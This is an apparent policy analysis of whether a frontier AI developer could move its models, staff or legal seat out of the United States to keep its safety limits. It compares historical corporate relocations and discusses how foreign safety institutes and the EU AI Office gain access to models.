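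The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, can also review deals that give a foreigner control of an American business. Its rules do not count a company as foreign if Americans ultimately own most of it, so moving the company's seat abroad without changing its owners might avoid review.

The contracts for compute would remain in force after the move. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, counted $417 billion of future leases for compute and infrastructure in Anthropic's filing. Large contracts like these commonly require the supplier's consent before a customer can transfer them to another company. Suppliers that want to be paid would probably agree, but the US government would have time to talk to them first.

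Moving the company's legal seat alone would change little. US export law applies its controls on "U.S. persons" to anyone in the United States, including a foreign company's office there. Anthropic's engineers would still be in San Francisco, and most of its servers would still be in American states. Anthropic would have to move its people and computing too to become meaningfully more independent of the US government.

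### Letting a foreign subsidiary hold the models

Anthropic could start more quickly by having a subsidiary in Britain or Norway train new models and keep the weights. This would ordinarily need no shareholder vote or CFIUS review, because Anthropic would own the subsidiary. American companies often place valuable technology in foreign subsidiaries, and the tax rules are familiar, though expensive. The parent must charge a market price for the code and research it supplies, or section 367 may treat the transfer as a taxable sale.

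Now that the Diffusion Rule is gone, Anthropic could generally copy its weights to an allied country without a licence. The Commerce Department could stop this with one letter, and could also require a licence for the technical help that engineers in California give their colleagues abroad. Before a dispute began, the subsidiary would therefore need to have the weights, the training code and enough people who understood both.

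Anthropic's ownership of the subsidiary is the weak point of this route, because an American court can order Anthropic to use its control over it. Anthropic already has an Irish subsidiary that contracts with its European customers, and those customers lost access to Fable 5 in June along with everyone else.

Anthropic could reduce this risk by giving the subsidiary's voting shares to an independent European foundation, with a charter that required the company to keep the safety commitments. An American judge would then find it harder to conclude that Anthropic controlled the subsidiary. But Anthropic would have no say if the foundation interpreted the commitments loosely, and shareholders could reasonably ask what they had received in return for a frontier model.

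### Selling or licensing to a foreign company

CFIUS would almost certainly review a sale of Anthropic to a foreign company. The committee has 45 days for an initial review and usually up to 45 more for an investigation, after which the president has 15 days to decide. The president can block a sale that threatens national security, and courts cannot review that decision. However, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that companies have a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence. In March 2018, Trump blocked Broadcom, then legally based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm. An administration that called Anthropic essential to the military in one dispute and a danger to it in another could cite either claim as a reason to block its sale.

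A buyer would also be hard to find. The foreign firm would have to be worth more than $375 billion for the merged company to avoid being taxed as an American company. Very few European companies are that large, though ASML, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, was at the beginning of 2026.

A licence is more practical. Anthropic could give a European company the weights and the right to run them, for a fee. CFIUS reviews acquisitions and some investments, but not ordinary technology licences. Shareholders would vote only if the deal disposed of substantially all of Anthropic's assets. As with a subsidiary, Anthropic would have to send the weights abroad before Commerce issued an order.

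The safety commitments would then depend on the contract, because the European company would hold a working copy of the model and nothing else would stop it from removing the limits on use. Anthropic was in the same position when the Pentagon ran Claude Gov on its own systems. Anthropic could sue a licensee that broke the terms, but a lawsuit cannot retrieve copied weights, and the licensee's own government might have ordered the breach.

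### Leaving to start again

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI and started the company in 2021. Anthropic's staff could similarly leave to start a new company in Europe. California law makes most noncompete agreements unenforceable, so employees there can resign and join the new company the next day. The new company would owe nothing on Anthropic's compute contracts and would have no American shareholders to consult.

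The departing staff could take their general skills and experience but not the weights, code or confidential research. Anthropic could sue under US law over stolen trade secrets. Stealing them to benefit a foreign government would be economic espionage, punishable by up to 15 years in prison. A host government that financed the new company would have to be careful about what the founders brought with them.

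Visas are probably the easiest part. Britain's Global Talent visa does not require a job offer, and most EU countries issue a Blue Card to highly paid specialists who have one. Citizenship is harder, because US export controls on persons apply to American citizens wherever they live, and wealthy people who renounce their citizenship usually owe tax as if they had sold everything they own. Each co-founder holds about 240 million Anthropic shares, worth about $21 billion at the November price. At the top federal rate of 23.8 per cent, each co-founder's tax on those shares could approach $5 billion, although the co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

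A new company would also need years and a lot of compute. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in 2023, about two years after its founding, and training a leading model took far fewer chips then. Former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023, and its planned 44-megawatt site is well short of what frontier training takes.

The founders' departure could also weaken the commitments they left behind. The Class F share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain members of the company that holds it. If five resigned to start again in London, the other two could not keep it. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone, and he considers the Trust well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety.

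Of the four routes, licensing or an independently owned subsidiary could put a model beyond direct American orders fastest, if Anthropic acted before a dispute. Both would give someone else control over how the model was used. Starting again would let the founders keep that control, but they would begin without a model.

### What a host could promise

A host government could offer land, electricity, visas and money. It could also promise that its courts would not enforce American orders against the company. That promise would protect servers and staff in the host country, but not an American bank account or a director who travelled to New York.

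A government would find it harder to promise that it will never make the Pentagon's demand itself. Mining and oil companies face a similar problem when they invest in a country whose laws may change, so they often negotiate stabilisation clauses, under which the state compensates them if new laws cost them money. A developer could ask for a clause covering its weights and its limits on military use. If the government broke it, the developer would probably receive damages only after years of arbitration, and the army would have been using the model in the meantime. Parliaments can also change the law despite an earlier government's promise, and in Britain no parliament can bind the next one.

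Some hosts would be more sympathetic to Anthropic's policies than others. Austria is militarily neutral and has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so its government has little reason to object to Anthropic's limit on them. Britain has argued that existing law is sufficient to govern these weapons, and its armed forces would be more likely than Austria's to want the kind of use that Anthropic refused the Pentagon.

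No European host could promise chips, because the US government can restrict their sale.

### What European law would require

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, would support several of Anthropic's commitments. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model for testing, restrict the model or take it off the market, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Based on a full year at that rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

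Anthropic already has these duties for models it sells in the EU, so moving there would add few new ones. The move would give the officials who enforce these duties easier access to the company's staff and servers. This could be an advantage for a developer that wants to keep its release tests despite commercial pressure, because a legal duty is harder to drop than a voluntary policy.

The AI Act would not help with the original dispute, because it excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European defence ministry could therefore demand unrestricted use of Claude without breaking the Act, and Anthropic could not cite the Act to justify refusing. European human rights law limits surveillance more than it limits weapons, but in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk if they have adequate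 safeguards.

European governments also have powers of compulsion. France widened its power to requisition people, goods and services for national defence in 2023. Britain can block a foreign purchase of a company or its technology on security grounds, and AI is one of the sectors in which buyers of companies must seek approval. In 2022 it used the same law to stop the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. A developer that moved to Britain might need permission to sell or license its models if it later wanted to leave that way.

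### Britain's order to Apple

In January 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide access to files that customers had stored in iCloud with the company's strongest encryption. Apple does not hold the keys to those files, so it could comply only by weakening the encryption. The order, which reportedly covered users worldwide, was a technical capability notice. British law forbids recipients to disclose such notices, and the public learned of this one from *The Washington Post*.

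Apple withdrew the encryption feature from British users in February and challenged the order before a special tribunal. The government asked the tribunal to keep the existence of the case secret, but it refused in April. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand after talks with the Trump administration. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Britain had issued a new order, limited to British users' data.

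British law allows the government to give these notices to telecommunications operators, a term that may include a company offering an AI chat service. A notice could require the company to make customers' conversations readable to investigators. AI developers can usually read those conversations already, so an order to weaken a security measure that also protects the weights would be more worrying. The developer might not be allowed to disclose the notice to its customers, its outside testers or the other governments that relied on its promises.

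American pressure helped Apple resist the British order. The US government objected because the order threatened Americans' data and an American company. If Anthropic moved to London to escape the US government and then received a British notice, it could hardly expect the same help.

### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, which is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips for cars and other products. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took the power to block or reverse the company's decisions for up to a year, including any to move assets, staff or technology. He used a 1952 law meant to secure essential goods in an emergency, which no minister had used this way before. He said the company's management had serious shortcomings and that Europe might lose important knowledge. In a separate case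 brought by other executives, an Amsterdam court suspended the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng.

If the Dutch government can stop a chip company from moving its technology out of the country, it could try to stop an AI developer from leaving with its weights. A law about the supply of goods might not cover model weights, but the developer would have to obey while a court decided whether it did.

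US actions were also part of the background. Wingtech was on the Entity List, and the day before the Dutch order, Commerce had extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Dutch court documents showed that American officials had said in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to obtain an exemption. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and had its own complaints about how Zhang ran the company, so the documents do not establish why it acted.

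China retaliated within days by stopping exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in its Chinese factory. Carmakers began to run short, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. Zhang remained suspended under the court's decision. The Netherlands, a rich country with an important chip industry, had kept its order in force for seven weeks against a government that controlled chips its neighbours' factories needed.

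### Whether a smaller host could hold out

The US government would have similar leverage over a country that hosted Anthropic. It could restrict the country's access to new chips, threaten tariffs or make defence cooperation harder. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. Canada sells most of its exports to the United States, so most European countries would be under less pressure, but few would want a trade war over one company's terms of service.

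European countries have sometimes resisted US pressure together. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight of them, including Norway and Britain, with tariffs over Greenland. EU leaders discussed retaliation, and he withdrew the threat within days. He said he had reached a framework agreement with the head of NATO, so it is uncertain how much Europe's response mattered. The EU also has a law that lets it restrict trade and investment if another country uses economic coercion against a member state. Austria could ask for that help, but Norway and Britain are outside the EU and so not eligible.

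How long a host held out would also depend on the kind of pressure the US government applied. A small country could easily refuse to enforce an American order in its own courts. It could probably also put up with diplomatic complaints about a developer that employed thousands of people and paid a lot of tax. It would find it much harder to persist if the US withheld chips from every data centre in the country, because local universities, hospitals and businesses would suffer for Anthropic's refusal. Austria or Norway alone would probably look for a compromise within months, and the developer's safety commitments could be part of its offer. The EU as a whole could hold out longer in a trade dispute, but only if governments that gained nothing from Anthropic's presence in Austria agreed to share the cost.

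## Companies and computing that moved under political pressure

No frontier AI developer is known to have left its home country over a safety policy. Other companies have moved themselves or their computers abroad to escape a ban, a war, a change of sovereign or a new law, and their experience is the best available guide to how such a move might go. The important facts in each case are what the company took with it, how long the move took, how the home government responded, and whether the company kept what it had moved to protect.

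### Bitcoin miners after China's ban

Bitcoin mining is the closest case of computing hardware crossing borders in large amounts. Miners use specialised machines to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the first to find it earns new bitcoins. In September 2019 China had 75.53 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining power, according to *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021).

In May and June 2021 the Chinese authorities ordered Bitcoin miners to shut down. The computing power used for Bitcoin mining worldwide fell by 38 per cent in June. The drop roughly matched China's share just before the ban, so Rauchs concludes that Chinese miners all stopped at about the same time. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) dates the low point to 27 June and a nearly full recovery to 21 December.

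The United States gained most. Its share rose from 16.8 per cent at the end of April to 35.4 per cent at the end of August, but part of that rise came from the fall in the world total. With 38 per cent of the world's machines shut down, the American share would have reached 27 per cent without any new machines. The absolute figures are a better guide. American mining grew from 26 exahashes per second in June to 71 in January 2022. At an assumed 30 to 50 joules per trillion guesses, the extra machines needed between 1.3 and 2.2 gigawatts, which is close to what Anthropic expected to have from Amazon and Google by the end of 2026. Some of these machines came from China and others were new, and American mining had been growing before the ban.

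Much of the recovery took place in China. The Cambridge figures imply that the world total grew by about 67 exahashes per second between August and January, and about 40 of those came from miners reporting from China. China's reported share was zero in July and August, then 22 per cent in September, and nobody could have built that many hidden sites in a month. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance relies on locations reported by mining pools, which are groups of miners who share their earnings. It thinks many Chinese miners had kept running all summer and used foreign internet addresses to hide their location. If so, fewer machines left China than the summer figures suggested, and some of the growth recorded abroad up to August was really mining in China.

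Kazakhstan changed its policy towards Bitcoin miners quickly. Its share of global Bitcoin mining more than doubled between April and August 2021, to 18.1 per cent. Power cuts followed towards the end of the year, and the country lost internet access for a week in January 2022. The government raised taxes on miners and began to pursue unregistered ones. By January, mining there had fallen 9 per cent from its October peak.

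Miners could move in months because their machines are easy to house and run. Each is about the size of a shoebox, is cooled by its own fans, runs independently of the others, needs only a slow internet connection and can stop whenever electricity is short. The miners usually owned their machines, and Chinese officials are not known to have tried to keep the equipment in the country. A frontier developer rents most of its chips, which are installed in dense, liquid-cooled racks, so it could not ship them abroad even if the United States allowed it. Moving AI compute would therefore take at least six months, and probably much longer.

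### What Yandex gave up to leave Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Russian search company Yandex had a Dutch parent company whose shares traded on Nasdaq in New York, but nearly all of its business was in Russia. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares within days. The owners could not sell the business freely because foreign sellers of Russian assets needed the Russian government's approval.

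Yandex negotiated with the Kremlin for around 18 months, according to the Daily Sabah, before its parent company agreed in February 2024 to sell the Russian business to a group of investors for 475 billion roubles. The price reflected an official demand that foreign sellers sell for at least 50 per cent below market value. Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* (2024) reports that the businesses being sold had generated more than 95 per cent of the group's revenue. Nebius' *YNV announces successful completion of the divestment of its Russia-based businesses* gives their agreed value as about $5.4 billion.

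The sale of Yandex's Russian business closed in July 2024, almost 29 months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Dutch parent, Yandex N.V., received $2.8 billion in cash and 162.5 million of its own shares, and had to stop using the Yandex name by the end of the month, according to Interfax's *Netherlands-based Yandex N.V. exits capital of Russian Yandex* (2024). It renamed itself Nebius and kept a cloud computing business, some smaller ventures and a data centre in Finland. Silicon Republic's *Dutch-owned Yandex sells Russian assets in $5.4bn deal* puts the renamed company's staff at 1,300. Trading in its shares resumed in October 2024.

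The owners regained the access they wanted to Western investors and suppliers. Nebius soon announced that it would triple the capacity of its Finnish site to 75 megawatts, and in September 2025 it won a $17.4 billion contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing, mostly from a new site in New Jersey. A small remnant of a company can evidently grow fast if it keeps good engineers and can buy chips. But Nebius grew by moving closer to the United States, where the chips come from, which a developer leaving the United States could not do.

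Yandex's Russian users stayed with the part of the company that was sold. The group had already handed its news service to VK, a state-controlled social media company, in 2022. If Yandex had left to protect a rule, such as one about which searches it would report to the police, the rule would have survived only in the small part of the business that left. An American developer that split in the same way could keep its usage limits in the part that moved to Europe, while a new owner in California ran the original models without them.

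### Jardine Matheson's move to Bermuda

A company can also move its legal seat and leave almost everything else in place. Jardine Matheson, a British trading house, had been in Hong Kong since the 1840s. In March 1984, while Britain was negotiating the colony's return to China, the firm announced that its holding company would move to Bermuda. Its offices, property and staff stayed in Hong Kong. The directors wanted the company's ownership to fall under a British legal system after the 1997 handover, with final appeal to judges in London.

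The colonial government did not stop Jardine's move, though the announcement shook Hong Kong's stock market. Beijing responded later, by commercial means. In 1992 Chinese officials objected when Hong Kong awarded a new container terminal to a group that included Jardine, and the project stalled for years. They also accused the company of backing the last governor's democratic reforms. Jardine delisted from the Hong Kong exchange at the end of 1994, after the regulator refused to exempt it from the takeover code.

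Jardine's move achieved its purpose. Its ownership remained under Bermudan law, and its Hong Kong businesses carried on after 1997. The move did not entitle it to contracts or permits from officials who disliked it. Jardine had thirteen years to prepare, and it was protecting its shareholders' rights, which a court can enforce from a distance. A court in London could do much less for a developer whose model was running in a data centre in Texas.

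### American encryption written abroad

In the 1990s American software companies faced an export rule much like the one Commerce used against Anthropic in 2026. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market products only with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations. In January 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke such a key in three and a half hours. Each additional bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key, which Americans could freely buy at home, would have taken 2^88 times as long. The companies wanted to sell one secure product to everybody, but the intelligence agencies and the FBI argued that selling strong encryption worldwide would hide the messages of terrorists and hostile armies.

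Some of them had the strong version written in another country. C2Net, a small Californian firm, had programmers outside the United States write all the encryption in its web server. Network Associates, which owned the email encryption program PGP, used an exemption for printed books. PGP's makers had published its source code on paper, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe, led by a Norwegian programmer, scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild it. The following year Network Associates announced that its Dutch subsidiary would sell a version a Swiss company had produced from the published code. RSA Data Security opened an Australian office in early 1999 and hired two local programmers who had already written a widely used encryption library.

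These companies moved very little. Their headquarters, owners and most of their engineers stayed in the United States, and the new products took months or a couple of years to appear. They had to keep their American experts away from the foreign work, because rules issued in December 1996 required a licence for "technical assistance" by Americans to foreign developers of strong encryption. When Sun Microsystems said in 1997 that it would sell software from a Russian company it partly owned, the Commerce Department looked into whether Sun had helped to write it, and Sun held the product back.

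In December 1998 the US government also persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls, to restrict exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits. This achieved little, since members applied the limits in their own way and knowledge of how to build strong encryption had already spread. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export strong retail encryption after a single government review.

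By then the companies had largely kept the policy they wanted, since they could sell strong encryption to foreign customers. Offshore development was one reason, along with industry lobbying, bills in Congress and lawsuits over whether computer code counts as speech. The most visible effect of the foreign products was to weaken the case for the controls, because American rules could no longer keep the technology from anyone and mainly cost American companies sales.

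Anthropic made a similar argument in June 2026, when it showed that a Chinese model could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. The comparison with encryption holds only for abilities that foreign models already have, and officials are most likely to want control over the abilities that they lack. Encryption software also ran on any personal computer, so the government in the 1990s had no supply of chips to withhold.

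### Proton's new servers

Proton, the Swiss provider of encrypted email, began to move before the surveillance rules it feared had passed. The Swiss government proposed the rules for online services in early 2025. They would have made many more companies identify their users and required the larger ones to keep records of communications for six months. Officials wanted to treat online services more like telephone companies, which already had such duties. Proton objected that it could not offer privacy while carrying out the data collection its service was meant to prevent.

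In July 2025 the Swiss company Proton launched an AI assistant called Lumo and put its servers in Germany. Proton announced that most of its physical infrastructure would also move abroad, including to Norway, and that it was investing more than €100 million in the European Union. The Swiss government is not known to have taken any action against the company.

A move like this is easy for a company of Proton's size. Lumo ran on small models whose weights other developers had published, so Proton had no secret weights to move across a border and needed far fewer chips than a frontier developer. It was also installing new equipment abroad and could let the old servers run until they wore out.

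Proton's headquarters and legal seat remain in Geneva, so Swiss authorities can still give it orders. In 2021 it recorded a French climate activist's IP address under a binding Swiss order. If the new rules became law while Proton was still a Swiss company, having servers in Germany might not exempt it. Germany's rules could also become stricter, since the EU has debated for years whether to require messaging services to scan for images of child abuse. Moving early gives Proton the option to leave quickly, but it has not yet had to test whether foreign servers alone would protect its users.

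### Manus and the reach of Beijing

Manus shows what a home government can do after a company appears to have left. The company makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. It started in China in 2022 as Butterfly Effect and released its agent in March 2025. The American investment firm Benchmark invested $75 million the next month (Deutscher, 2026, *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*). That summer, Manus moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore and closed its operations in China. Meta bought it in December for about $2 billion.

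Several Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks of the news (荣, 2026, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*). In March 2026 the authorities summoned Manus's chief executive Xiao Hong and chief scientist Ji Yichao to Beijing, then barred them from leaving the country, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale.

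The one-sentence order gave no reasons. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) explains that this was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to reverse a completed deal. The commission referred to the Manus "project" instead of naming a legal entity, which the law firm takes as a sign that officials were focusing on the underlying Chinese business rather than the company's new address. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reported that Meta insisted the deal had "complied fully with applicable law".

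China argued that engineers had developed the technology there and that Manus had moved only to sell it to an American giant. A research institute at Fudan University compared the move to taking a bath, meaning that Manus had tried to wash off its origins. Any government that pays to educate engineers and then sees a rival state's largest companies buy their work might feel the same. But the argument has no obvious limit, because a company's origins stay the same even if its address, staff and owners all change.

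Meta obeyed, although it is an American company and Manus was a Singaporean one. It had good reason to, because Chinese advertisers bring it billions of dollars a year and the people who ran Manus could not leave China. By early June, Meta had shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back for $2 billion, and its founders took charge again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Singapore did not side with the company. According to a Caixin headline, its position was that nothing had broken local law and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

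In August Beijing was planning to lift the travel ban, and Xiao told employees he expected to be back in Singapore soon. It is unclear whether he has returned. Manus lost the freedom to choose its owner, but it kept its product and its Singapore headquarters and is doing well. On 8 October it announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a reported valuation of $4 billion, twice what Meta had paid. The lead investors were Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, both with long histories in China, and Tencent also invested. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) adds that the firm has considered a joint venture incorporated in China, as a step towards selling shares in Hong Kong in 2027 or later.

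Beijing then moved to general rules on foreign investment and technology exports. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) describes how, since 1 July, the government has supervised Chinese companies' foreign investments from start to finish, with explicit reference to national security. On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to 荣, companies would need permission to transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use there, pass control of the company to foreigners, or install an unpublished model in a foreign data centre. The controls would cover models trained with at least 10^26 calculations, those with two trillion weights or more, and any that rank among the world's ten best. Consultation closed on 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of the announcement.

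An American version of these rules would block most of the ways Anthropic could put a model beyond the US government's reach. The Chinese proposal is milder than the June order on Fable 5 in one respect, because it leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology that is already public. A Chinese developer could therefore free a model from the controls by publishing its weights in time, but this would not help a developer that limits how its models are used.

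### How far the cases apply to frontier AI

The table compares the six cases. "Home government" includes Beijing in Jardine's case, because China was about to take over Hong Kong.

| Case | What moved | What stayed | Time taken | Home government's response | Kept what it left to protect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin miners, China, 2021 | Machines, mainly to the US and Kazakhstan | Many machines, running covertly | Under six months for the world total to recover | Banned mining but let the machines go | Yes, they went on mining |
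| Yandex, Russia, 2022–24 | Foreign businesses, 1,300 staff and a Finnish data centre | Over 95 per cent of revenue, and the brand | 29 months | Had to approve the sale and demanded half price | Only in the part that left |
| Jardine Matheson, Hong Kong, 1984 | Legal seat | Offices, property and staff | Under a year | Beijing later opposed a port contract | Yes, for ownership rights |
| Encryption firms, US, 1996–2000 | Development of some products | Headquarters and most engineers | Months to two years per product | Restricted American help, then relaxed the rules | Largely |
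| Proton, Switzerland, 2025 | New servers | Legal seat and headquarters | Began within months | None known | So far, but untested |
| Manus, China, 2025–26 | Headquarters and core staff | Founders' ties to China | Months to move; the order came four months after the sale | Held the founders, reversed the sale, wrote new rules | No |

Moving early helped Proton and Jardine, but Manus also moved before anyone had told it not to, so timing does not explain the whole pattern. A better explanation is how much each home government wanted to keep what was leaving. The Swiss government had little to lose when Proton moved its servers. The Chinese government wanted the miners gone, but it wanted to keep Manus's technology and pursued the company into another country. Frontier AI is most like the Manus case, because the US government has called Anthropic essential to the military and few foreign companies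 could replace what it makes.

The American response would probably differ from the Chinese one. US officials generally cannot keep a founder in the country without a criminal charge, and a company can challenge most of their orders in court. The US government's attempt to control encryption is a better guide to how it behaves. It restricted what Americans could do for foreign developers and asked its allies to adopt matching rules. Those controls failed, but encryption code could be printed in a box of books and, unlike a frontier model, needed no special chips.

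A sample of six famous cases also makes leaving look easier than it is, because a company that asks its government for permission, is refused and stays has good reason to keep quiet. Sun's Russian software plan is one of the few abandoned ones that became public. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that ByteDance and the AI developer Moonshot had received warnings about taking American investment. Any moves those warnings prevented would not appear in a table like this one. In the other direction, the sample misses founders who expect trouble and start their companies abroad, so they never have to move. Fortune suggests that Chinese founders may now be doing this.

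Among the known cases, no company took a large and scarce technology out of its home country against the government's wishes and kept control of it. These six cases were hand-picked, so they cannot be used to estimate the odds that a developer would succeed, but the missing cases are probably failures more often than successes.

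## What the location of compute means for international oversight

If frontier developers mostly stay where they are, other countries have to check on them from abroad. Those countries have good reason to do so, because a model that can find flaws in banking software puts banks everywhere at risk. Whether they can depends on what the developer's home government and the governments hosting its data centres allow.

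### What an outside overseer needs

An overseer, such as a foreign regulator or an international body, first has to know where large training runs happen and how large they are. It also needs access to the finished models, preferably with the safeguards switched off, since filters can hide what a model can do. To check that a developer has declared all its training, it may have to send inspectors into data centres. It also needs a way to make the developer fix any problems it finds.

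| Need | What an outsider can do without permission | What the home government can block | What the host government can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of training runs | Find large sites from satellite images | The developer's reports to foreigners | The site operator's reports |
| Access to models | Test what the developer sells to the public | Access to any model under its export law | Little, short of closing the site |
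| Inspection of sites | Nothing | The developer's cooperation during a visit | Entry to the building |
| Enforcement | Close its own market and fine local subsidiaries | The developer's compliance with a foreign order | Any attempt to stop the machines |

The United States is both home and host for most of Anthropic's compute, so it can block all four. At Tydal the powers are divided between Norway and the United States. Norway could let inspectors into the building, but the US Commerce Department could require a licence before Anthropic showed them the weights.

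*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes three groups that ask for access to models: governments that want to assess them, independent evaluators that want to test their safety, and cybersecurity staff who want to use them to repair their own systems. An order that excludes foreigners affects all three groups, even if officials meant it only for hackers.

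### Whether foreign evaluators lost access in June 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had better access to Anthropic's models than any other foreign government body. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only non-American government organisation to receive the first Mythos model for safety testing when Anthropic announced it in April, and AISI released its findings six days later.

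A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had also tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their release that month (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that AISI had spent part of the weeks before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. The export order of 12 June therefore came too late to stop the first round of tests.

What happened to AISI's access after that is less certain. The order's wording covered foreign government testers, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, though a government tester may have its own arrangement. The minister told the Lords that both models were unavailable worldwide, but nobody asked her whether that included AISI. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) counts foreign safety institutes among those the restrictions affected.

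Two other reports suggest that an informal exception is unlikely. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Britain asked the White House to exempt it, and that a source close to Trump said there was "zero chance". Defense One (2026) relayed a claim that even a US agency's own red teams, which attack systems to find their weaknesses, had lost access to Mythos because their permission came through Anthropic's partner programme. When Commerce relaxed the order on 26 June, it did so only for organisations in the United States.

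AISI very probably lost access to both models for the eighteen days of the order, although no official has publicly confirmed this. It had access to Mythos 5 again in July, when it was running cybersecurity evaluations on the model (AISI, 2026).

The gap came at a bad time for outside scrutiny, because Commerce and Anthropic disagreed about whether Fable's safeguards were too weak, and AISI knew those safeguards well. If AISI had lost access, it could not test the Amazon researchers' technique itself, and foreign governments had to rely on CAISI. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order, though its reported verdict favoured Anthropic.

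Even with full access, AISI would have had no power over a release. One peer said in the same Lords debate that AISI had found ways round both models' safeguards before launch and that Anthropic had released Fable 5 anyway. The minister did not dispute this or take up the peer's suggestion of a legal power to delay dangerous models.

Other countries had less access to lose. According to Chatham House, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of talks, and the EU lost it within days. Kim Myuhng-joo, who heads South Korea's safety institute, told Yoo (2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*) that delegates from national safety institutes met in Seoul in July and asked the US government to inform them earlier if it planned to restrict access again. South Korea had already seen that Washington could limit access without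 an order. A news report reproduced by Rep. Liccardo's office says that US officials had considered export controls because Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecoms company. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, and the officials held off.

### The request of September

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without giving it to AISI first. This was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that the EU's cybersecurity agency did not have the model either.

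An explanation emerged three weeks later, when *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is a sensible worry about a model that finds software flaws, since every organisation that gets it early is another place it could leak from. The White House also asked for a delay, not a permanent ban.

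The official's second reason was that "they're American companies". He described the request as standing policy for every new frontier model, but AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. Either the policy was newer than he suggested or OpenAI had not followed it. It is also unclear whether Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back because of the request or had decided to do so anyway.

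By 11 October the administration had dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI may again receive American models early if the developers agree. The administration did not have to amend a law or withdraw a formal order, and could renew the request just as easily. A developer that Commerce had shut down once would find it hard to refuse a renewed request.

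### What the EU AI Office can enforce

AISI tests models by invitation, but the European Commission's AI Office has legal powers. The EU's AI Act applies to any general-purpose model that a company places on the EU market, wherever the company trained it or keeps the servers. A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If it knows that a model's training will pass the Act's compute threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission.

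If the AI Office suspects that a model running in Virginia and sold to customers in Germany could help people make weapons, it can demand documents under Article 91, including the safety tests. Article 92 then lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, through an API like the one customers use or by other technical means, including access to the source code. If the evaluation confirms the risk, the Commission can order the model off the market. The Commission can also fine a developer that refuses to give the evaluators access.

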